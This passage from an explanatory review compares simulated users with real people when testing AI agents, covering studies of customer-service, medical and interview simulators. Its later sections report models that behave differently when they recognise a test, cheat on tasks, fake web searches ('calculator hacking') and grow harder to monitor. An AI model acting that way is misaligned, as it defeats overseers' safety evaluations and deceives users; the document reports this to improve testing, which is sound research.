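A different model scored highest on each part, and a simulator that combined the six top results would reach only about 82. Style and ratings account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on task outcomes but had an index of only 60.3, so an agent can succeed about as often with simulated users as with people even when the simulated users' messages are unlike those people write.

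More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, except in the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. More capable models than these 31 now exist, so the scores don't show how closely today's best models would resemble people.

### What the simulated customers did differently

Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o's conversation took three turns, and the participant's took eight.

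Some simulators also gave more information than people did. UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. It hedged in 3.0% of messages, compared with 7.3% for people, and used words of certainty, such as "definitely", in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. GPT-4o, by contrast, hedged twice as often as people.

When an agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, a human participant repeated "Wrong reservation" and refused to confirm the change. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and suggested something else for the agent to do in the meantime. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs.

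The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers and with up to 77.8% of those played by a general-purpose model. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but less often with all four models trained to simulate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following long role-play instructions, which is consistent with the models' low scores on the index.

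Real customers may differ from the simulators more than these participants did. The researchers kept only the human conversations that passed screening by GPT-5, which checked, among other things, whether the person had made a reasonable effort. This screening removes spam, but it may also have removed some of the careless or impatient behaviour that simulators lack.

### The persona prompt that lowered the score

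The persona prompt that lowered GPT-5 mini's index by about six points told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It had mixed effects on the 50 tasks tested:

| Share of messages | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
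| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulated customer became less polite, as intended, but showed less emotion despite being told to be frustrated. The score for reactions fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. These two changes are enough to explain nearly all of the drop in the index.

The drop also shows a weakness in the Dice score, which is very sensitive to rare features. The share of emotional messages fell by only six in a thousand, but the feature's score fell from 100 to 70. Because the reaction part averages just three features, this change alone lowered that part's score by about 10 points. The persona prompt may well have made the simulator worse, but a six-point drop on 50 tasks is not strong evidence that it did.

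### Can the index be gamed?

As defined, the index can be gamed, because its behavioural parts compare average rates of words and patterns. A script could score well on those parts by being polite in 15% of its messages, hedging in 7% and sending three-word fragments in 29%, without using any information about the customer's task.

If such a script averaged 95 over the four parts, it would score higher than the 91.7 that people score when compared with one another. Even with zero for both outcomes and ratings, its index would be at least 63, above the 62.0 scored by UserLM-8b and the 59.2 scored by Claude Opus 4.

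Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their index is a summary that can't replace its parts, and that matching words is only approximate. The reaction part counts emotional or accusatory words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans acting out assigned roles, with only three people per task. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to use one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it. This guards against a simulator that memorises particular people, but not against one that follows a script matching the averages, because the averages barely differ between groups.

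Because the index could be gamed, a high score is weaker evidence that a simulator resembles people, especially if the simulator was tuned to the index. This is less of a problem for the finding that existing simulators differ from people, since nobody had tuned the 31 models to these features and most differed widely from people on them. A separate language classifier that doesn't use the index's word lists rated 70% of the default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

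### Why a realistic transcript is not enough

Another way to test realism is to show a judge one conversation and ask whether a person could have written the user's side. The raters in the disclosure-gate study made a similar judgement about single messages. This method can detect a clumsy simulator, but it can't show whether a believable behaviour happens too often.

Suppose half of all customers with two items to exchange name both at once and the other half bring up the second one later, but a simulator names both at once in 95% of conversations. Each transcript looks realistic because many real customers do the same. But an agent that never asks about further items will have trouble with half of the real customers and only 5% of the simulated ones.

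The total variation distance measures this difference by adding up the absolute gaps between the two sets of shares and halving the result. Here it is $\frac{1}{2}(|0.50-0.95| + |0.50-0.05|) = 0.45$, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built realsim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones. They selected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in which someone spent at least four turns on one task. These covered 16 fields, from travel planning to mental health. A model summarised each task, and seven simulator set-ups attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Realsim compares the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, readability and vocabulary, personal details, knowledge, and language errors.

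The table shows five of the set-ups. "Generic" simulators were told only to act as a human user, while "informed" ones had a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The last two columns give distances from people, multiplied by 100.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | – | – |
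| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted users gave far more positive feedback than people did and talked more about their relationships, past activities and plans. Adding a persona made the personal details less realistic and barely changed the feedback. A persona gives the model something to talk about, but real users seldom tell a chatbot so much about themselves.

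Other differences appeared only within a particular field. People applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while the requests GPT-4o-mini generated tended to be questions about how to improve a résumé. A test with these simulated users would therefore measure how well a chatbot gives advice more than how well it writes, even if each request sounded natural. People also expressed sadness more often when working on songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this pattern.

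UserLM was the closest to real users overall, but it had two advantages. It was trained on data from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations. Liu and colleagues also applied its developers' 25-word limit on messages, which partly explains why its messages were short.

### Behaviours that simulators miss and invent

Realsim uses categories chosen in advance. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) instead derive their categories from the data in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond, provide background and phrase things. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts similar descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compare the share of real conversations in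 each group, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$.

They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

$$\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \text{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

The first is large when the simulator misses things that people commonly do, and the second is large when it often does things that people rarely do. In the example of the two exchanges, the first is larger (0.83 compared with 0.49, using natural logarithms) because the simulator's main fault is almost never mentioning an item late. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error by comparing $P$ and $Q$ each with their average.

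Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two matched sets of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For the closest simulators, it was 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing, about nine and twenty times as much. The two directions of the comparison gave similar values for most simulators, so these simulators were both missing human behaviours and adding their own.

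When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, the groups made up mainly of real users contained terse, businesslike messages and direct orders, while those made up mainly of simulated users contained greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. The model was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors, so it wasn't simply too agreeable.

The simulators were often more like one another than like people. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Several simulated users may react to an agent in the same way only because they share habits.

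Mixing different simulators helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two similar models, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, was worse than using Gemma alone.

Fifteen people checked whether the groups made sense by picking which of three descriptions came from a different group, and they were right 86.7% of the time. A more serious problem is that the people in WildChat were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes for users to correct, so part of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. Realsim has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues avoided it by giving people and simulators the same agent.

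These choices have a large effect on which simulators look realistic:

| Simulator | User-Sim Index, rank of 31 | Coding, rank of 24 | Writing, rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27th | 1st | 2nd |
| HumanLM | 31st | 2nd | 5th |
| UserLM-8b | Joint 23rd | 7th | 1st |

HumanLM, which was trained to predict people's opinions, came second in coding and last in customer service. Both the methods and the tasks differ. A τ-bench customer has to remember an order number, several preferences and a fallback plan, while a WildChat user has a short, general goal. UserLM's first place in writing also calls for caution because UserLM was trained on WildChat. A simulator that resembles people in one kind of conversation may therefore need to be compared with people again before it is used in another.

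### One simulated counterpart for each person

Simulated users can match a population without matching any particular person in it. *PRISM-X* compares them with people at both levels. 530 people from 52 countries chatted with four versions of an AI assistant. In separate rounds, they discussed anything they liked, something that mattered to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave.

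Another model scored both sets of users from 1 to 10:

| Trait | People | Simulated counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and ready agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating persona details | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

About 90% of people received the lowest possible score for flattery. The simulated users praised and agreed with the assistant from their first reply, and did so more as the conversation continued.

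The simulated users were much more alike than the people they represented. The researchers converted messages into numerical representations of meaning and measured the distance between every pair of users in the same round. They compared the human and simulated distances using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was above 0.90 in every round. The simulated users lost the most variety on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations had differed the most.

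The simulated users favoured safe, familiar subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. Only human users raised abortion, immigration to the UK, the war between Israel and the Palestinians, or news from after GPT-4o's training. A judge reading one chat about remote work would have no reason to object to it. But a developer who tested an assistant only with these simulated users would not see how it handles the missing subjects.

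The assistants tended to flatter more in their next reply when a human user became more flattering, but less when a simulated user did. Overall, they still flattered simulated users slightly more than human users.

After chatting, each user ranked the four assistants. The simulated users' combined ranking matched people's, and the assistants' strengths estimated from the two groups had a correlation of 0.98. But a simulated user picked the same favourite as its human counterpart only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A person's own ratings and ranking agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

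Position bias helps explain how the combined ranking could still be right. The simulated users ranked the first-listed assistant best in 44.9% of cases and the last-listed one best in 7.2%, whereas people slightly preferred the last position. Because the order was shuffled each time, this bias distorted individual rankings but largely cancelled out when they were combined. These results come from one older model with a simple persona prompt, and trained simulators may do better.

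### Reacting to a deliberately bad agent

A simulator could match people's behaviour with one agent but fail to react when the agent gets worse. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants. The good one was helpful and had a working search system, while the bad one misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched with incomplete product information. The 897 participants had 4,146 conversations without knowing which assistant they were using. Afterwards, they reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

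As intended, the bad agent raised average reported frustration from 0.06 to 0.16 and lowered satisfaction from 0.38 to 0.23. A realistic simulator should show a similar change, even without examples of people dealing with a bad agent.

Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators based on Gemini. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed. The second received the three most similar human conversations as examples before each message. They fine-tuned the third on human conversations. For this test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good agent.

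With the bad agent, the simulators that used human data showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The prompted simulator barely changed. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research article also called *ConvApparel*, describe it as unnaturally polite and patient. The retrieval method also worked when its examples came from the bad agent and it was tested with the good one.

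None of the simulators could pass for human, however. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a simple program using only words and pairs of words classified 92% of conversations correctly. A simulator can therefore react realistically without realistic wording, and realistic reactions may matter more when a developer wants to know whether a new agent will annoy people.

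Scores from such classifiers also depend on the data used to train them. A classifier trained on conversations from people and the prompted simulator gave fine-tuned conversations an average human-likeness score of 0.963. The fine-tuned simulator scored this high because it lacked the faults the classifier had learned to recognise, though it still wasn't equivalent to a person. The near-human classifier scores in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* may be high for a similar reason.

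The evidence on frustration is also limited, because it relies on a language model's judgements of how frustrated the simulated users were. When the model judged real users, it matched their own reports only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.17. Human observers did no better (0.12), though they agreed fairly well with the model (0.49), so much of what people felt evidently didn't show in what they typed. The simulators with human data learned to look frustrated at roughly the right times, but the test can't show whether they would also give up when a quietly annoyed customer would. It also covered only one kind of bad agent, and the participants were paid and knew they were using an experimental prototype, which may have made them more patient than ordinary shoppers.

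## Whether test results with simulated users hold for people

A simulated customer who is too polite can still be useful to a developer, as long as the test picks the right agent. A simulator can predict how well an agent will do with people without behaving like them, and the reverse is also possible. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* flattered the assistants far more than people did, yet their combined ranking of the four assistants matched people's.

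It also matters what the developer wants to predict. Choosing the best of several agents requires only the right order, while deciding whether an agent is good enough to release requires the right score. In this invented example, three agents serve people and two kinds of simulated user:

| Agent | Success with people | Cooperative simulator | Erratic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% | 54% |
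| B | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| C | 56% | 78% | 48% |
| Average | 48% | 70% | 48% |

The cooperative simulator adds 22 points to the score each agent gets with people. This keeps the agents in the correct order, with C first, but if the developer requires 60% for release, all three pass when none should. The erratic simulator's average score exactly matches the average with people, but it gives the highest score to the agent that does worst with them.

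Simulators rarely inflate every agent's score equally. Suppose C leads because it asks customers whether they have anything else to exchange. A simulated Rossi who names both items in his first message gives A and B the same information without being asked, and C's lead shrinks or disappears. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong when agents differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary. The studies described so far show both inflated scores and distorted rankings. Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and SimulatorArena's rankings matched people's well in tutoring but poorly in document writing.

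### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared people with simulated users on τ-bench's retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Over three runs of all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

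The gap of nearly nine points between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the largest of six possible comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen the tasks in training, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that possible exposure from the effect of the model's greater ability. Either way, two developers could publish quite different scores for the same agent because they used different simulated customers.

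For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from none to five, and picked three from each level. They removed names and character traits from the instructions so that neither people nor GPT-4o would act out a character. Rossi became "User b63", and his exchange was in the level with four successes.

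The researchers recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, except for one group of 22, and each participant attempted four tasks. Six groups were American, with three age bands of Standard American English speakers and three of people who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect used by many Black Americans. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

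The agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50% because of how the researchers chose the 18 tasks. With American participants, it averaged 45.2%. These averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. The expected calibration error, the average gap across the six levels of simulated success, was 15.1 percentage points.

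Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. A task with a long-run success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), which would put it in the 0% group. People would then appear to do better than the simulated customer even if the two were identical. This can't easily explain the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks, since chance affects the sorting most at the extremes, but that overestimate is based on only three tasks.

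#### Who the simulator represents worst

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although that comparison includes the group of 22. Every AAVE speaker in the study was Black and every Standard American English speaker was white, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Differences in success between countries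 were not significant.

No single simulated customer could have represented both American groups. One with a 50% success rate is about right on average for the first group but 11 points too high for the second. The Indian participants' average success rate was less than four points below the simulated one, but the calibration error was as large as for young AAVE speakers, so the simulator must have overestimated success on some tasks and underestimated it on others.

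Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect customers who leave things out or misunderstand. The 62.2% may be too high for real shops, because the participants were following written instructions. A real customer can forget to mention a thermostat but is unlikely to misread which one they want.

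#### A less polite customer

Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use them no more than once or twice per conversation and reran the 18 tasks. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans. It rose by 1.0 for Nigerians and 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

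The agent's overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, which moved the simulated average closer to most groups but further from the Standard American English speakers. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. The researchers take this as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but with five runs per task, some tasks would have moved even with the same prompt.

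They also tried giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Even the Indian improvement is puzzling, because the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the participants' 46.2%. A developer without human results couldn't have told which of these prompts helped. Since GPT-4o was the only agent, the study can't show whether any of the simulators would have ranked several agents correctly.

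### Simulated patients and medical chatbots

A simulated customer has clear instructions, but someone with a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Two separate groups of doctors had set the correct answers.

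The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model. They prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It consulted the same chatbots and answered the same two questions, ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
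| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients could have led a developer to the wrong decision. Real people did worse with the chatbots than by looking things up. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's success rate at just under half at most. The simulated patients' rate was 60.7%, which would have suggested that the chatbots were an improvement.

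The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line to predict people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell by the same amount. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing the right care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where the simulated scores had no predictive value. With ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error are wide, but even the upper end of the widest range is far below 1.

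The simulator's extreme scores explain some of the shallowness. In 26 of the 30 combinations, simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, while people's scores were more mixed. Such extreme scores produce a shallow slope even if the simulator puts the scenarios in the right order. The flat lines for naming conditions are harder to explain.

The conversations with people suggest what the simulated patients lacked. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of them, and 16 began with a message that left out information the chatbot needed. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all the conversations with people, but participants often left it out of their answer. A model playing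 the patient has the whole description in its prompt, and it can still use medical knowledge to choose between the chatbot's suggestions even when told it has none.

The study used chatbots from 2024 and one simple patient prompt. Better chatbots may ask about symptoms the user leaves out, and a simulated patient that discloses less may better predict results with people. But a developer who has only a simulated result still can't tell whether it holds for people.

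### Fifteen interview studies

The most favourable evidence comes from research on AI interviewers, which ask people open questions for market research, polling and social science. For *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) built simulated interviewees, then checked the results against a large human study.

Each simulated participant has a low, medium or high level of each of six traits: knowledge of the topic, understanding of the questions, reflexivity (the ability to analyse oneself), memory, verbosity and disclosure. These were condensed from 20 participant characteristics that affect how an interview goes, found by searching the literature on research interviews. A language model also writes 200 short memories for each participant, 194 about ordinary life and six about the interview topic. It marks some as sensitive, which makes the participant less likely to share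 them. For participants with low disclosure, it marks more memories as sensitive, including some that aren't very personal.

When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five memories closest to it in meaning, with random errors that depend on the participant's memory level. The simulator then writes an answer that fits the memories and the traits. When the interviewer asks a participant with low disclosure about their feelings, the whole answer must be a deflection such as "I just deal with it". The simulator has no mechanism for skilful questioning to unlock more disclosure, although a participant with medium disclosure may warm up slightly.

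Ivey and colleagues tested five existing AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. Each interviewer questioned 30 people on each topic, for a total of 15 studies and 450 people, and also questioned 30 simulated participants per topic. The researchers averaged 12 measures within each study and compared the 15 simulated averages with the 15 human ones. The mean correlation was 0.86. These are eight of the measures:

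| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's supportive remarks | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Interviewer's leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Planned topics covered in the answers | 0.95 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Relevant answers on unplanned topics | 0.90 | 0.71–0.97 |
| Length of answers | 0.85 | 0.61–0.95 |
| Volume of relevant material | 0.74 | 0.37–0.91 |
| Participant's overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25–0.88 |
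| Participant's comfort | 0.60 | 0.13–0.85 |

The interviewers also showed the same strengths and weaknesses with simulated participants as with people. One interviewer, LLMRoleplay, covered the most planned topics with both groups because it asked specific questions about each topic and followed up on thin answers. Another, InterviewGPT, tended to repeat questions. One person complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time, and a simulated participant objected after about five.

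#### What a correlation across five interviewers can show

Pearson's correlation between simulated results $x_i$ and human results $y_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so adding 22 points to every simulated result doesn't change $r$. In the invented example with three agents, the cooperative simulator's results have a correlation of 1 with people's, and the erratic simulator's have a correlation of −0.5. A high correlation is good evidence that an interviewer that does better in simulation will also do better with people, but it doesn't show what score people will give it. InterviewPlayground underestimated both comfort and overall experience.

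Having only five interviewers also limits what the result shows. The intervals in the table treat the 15 studies as independent, but each interviewer appears in three of them. If the studies contained only five independent results, the same calculation for a correlation of 0.86 would give an interval from about −0.09 to 0.99. The correct width is somewhere between that and the width in the table. A single very unusual interviewer, such as one that keeps repeating itself, can also produce a high correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish the other four. A developer comparing two versions of one interviewer needs to detect much smaller differences.

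Some of the measures are weak tests of the simulated participants, because an interviewer that makes supportive remarks will probably make them to anyone. Ivey and colleagues repeated the simulations with other models as the participant, including a very small one, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. With that model, the correlation was still 0.93 for both supportive remarks and leading questions, but only 0.09 for the volume of relevant material. The five measures of the interviewer's behaviour average 0.94, while the two measures of the participant's experience average about 0.64. Those two are also unstable. On comfort, a four-billion-parameter participant scored 0.96 and a nine-billion-parameter one from the same family scored 0.37.

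The simulation also relied partly on the human data. Ivey and colleagues finished the design before making the comparison, but then set the mix of traits to match how the human participants described themselves and how long their answers were. They also used the recorded interviews to estimate how long a simulated answer would take to say, which affects how many questions fit into 30 minutes. Someone testing interviewers on a new group of people would have to guess the trait mix and speaking times or run a pilot study.

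Comfort was hard to predict because people were less open about their discomfort during the interview than simulated participants were. Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. People more often kept quiet, let the interviewer continue probing and reported their discomfort afterwards. Expert judges had found the simulated participants as realistic as the human ones (3.51 and 3.34 out of 4, respectively), but they read only short excerpts, which can't show what a person has decided not to mention.

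Simulated users may be more dependable when the agent has most of the control, which could explain why InterviewPlayground succeeded while the medical study found large differences between people and simulated patients. In InterviewPlayground, an interviewer leads the conversation, and most of the measures describe what was said in it. With a medical chatbot, the user chooses what to bring up and then makes a decision, and people and simulated patients differed most in these two steps.

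### When the agent recognises the test

In all these studies, the error comes from the simulated user. Safety testing adds another source of error, because the agent may behave differently if it detects that the user is simulated. This would matter most in tests of whether an agent deceives users or helps with harmful requests.

A capable model could recognise simulated users by signs such as tidy messages and unusual politeness, and even the simple word-based program in *ConvApparel* could usually spot them. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of conversations with people but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of simulated users, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of conversations. Making the simulated users more polite or patient would not reveal the other 8 percentage points.

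Automated safety audits depend heavily on simulation. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model simulates each scenario for the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour such as deception.

For version 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks realism and rewrote the scenarios by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2% and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%. In the invented example, a 47.3% reduction would lower recognition from 80% to about 42% and raise the observed misbehaviour from 2% to nearly 6%. In Anthropic's tests, however, the rate of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. This is some evidence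 that test awareness had not been lowering the observed rate much, at least where the measure could detect that awareness.

Another project, from Anthropic's fellows programme, supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The audits' average win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and again the rate at which models cheated on tasks did not change significantly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built an extension of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In its audits, models considered whether they were being tested much less often than in ordinary Petri audits.

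More realistic tests haven't settled whether results hold outside testing. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in the AI Security Institute's tests, but the institute could not rule out that evaluation awareness had changed their behavior.

#### What the model thinks the test is for

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about what the evaluation was testing.

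An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the true purpose of the evaluation raised its success substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. For example, an agent that thinks a simulated user is testing its persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect with a real customer.

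A small experiment with a newer model fits this account. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line named what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement has little effect. But the experiment used a single environment and no simulated user.

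Counting how often a model mentions being tested is also becoming a less reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Overseers commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this relies on are weakening. If models write down less of their reasoning, a fall in stated suspicion could mean either that an audit has become more convincing or that suspicion has become harder to see.

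#### Replaying real users

One way to avoid the problem is to test without simulated users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Because real users wrote the messages, nothing in their style indicates that the conversation is a test.

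To check this, the researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. The copies labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for ordinary evaluations. Many of those evaluations were exam questions or coding problems with obvious formats, so the difference doesn't show how easily the copies could recognise a test from the simulated user alone.

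The replays also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. The researchers estimated the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for several GPT-5 models. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. They suspect the main cause was a different process for generating replies, which they have since corrected.

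Replay is a limited substitute for simulated users because the real user's messages were replies to an older model, and the test stops after the new model's first reply. It can't show whether the user would supply a missing fact if the new model asked for it, or leave if the model annoyed them. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of misbehaviour, but an agent like the one that served Rossi needs several turns to succeed or fail.

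## Whether agents trained on simulated users serve people better

Testing an agent with an unrealistic simulated user gives its developer a wrong score, but training with one changes the agent itself. An agent trained with a simulated Rossi who always names both items at once does not need to ask whether there is anything else. It can reach a near-perfect score without ever handling a customer who remembers the thermostat late.

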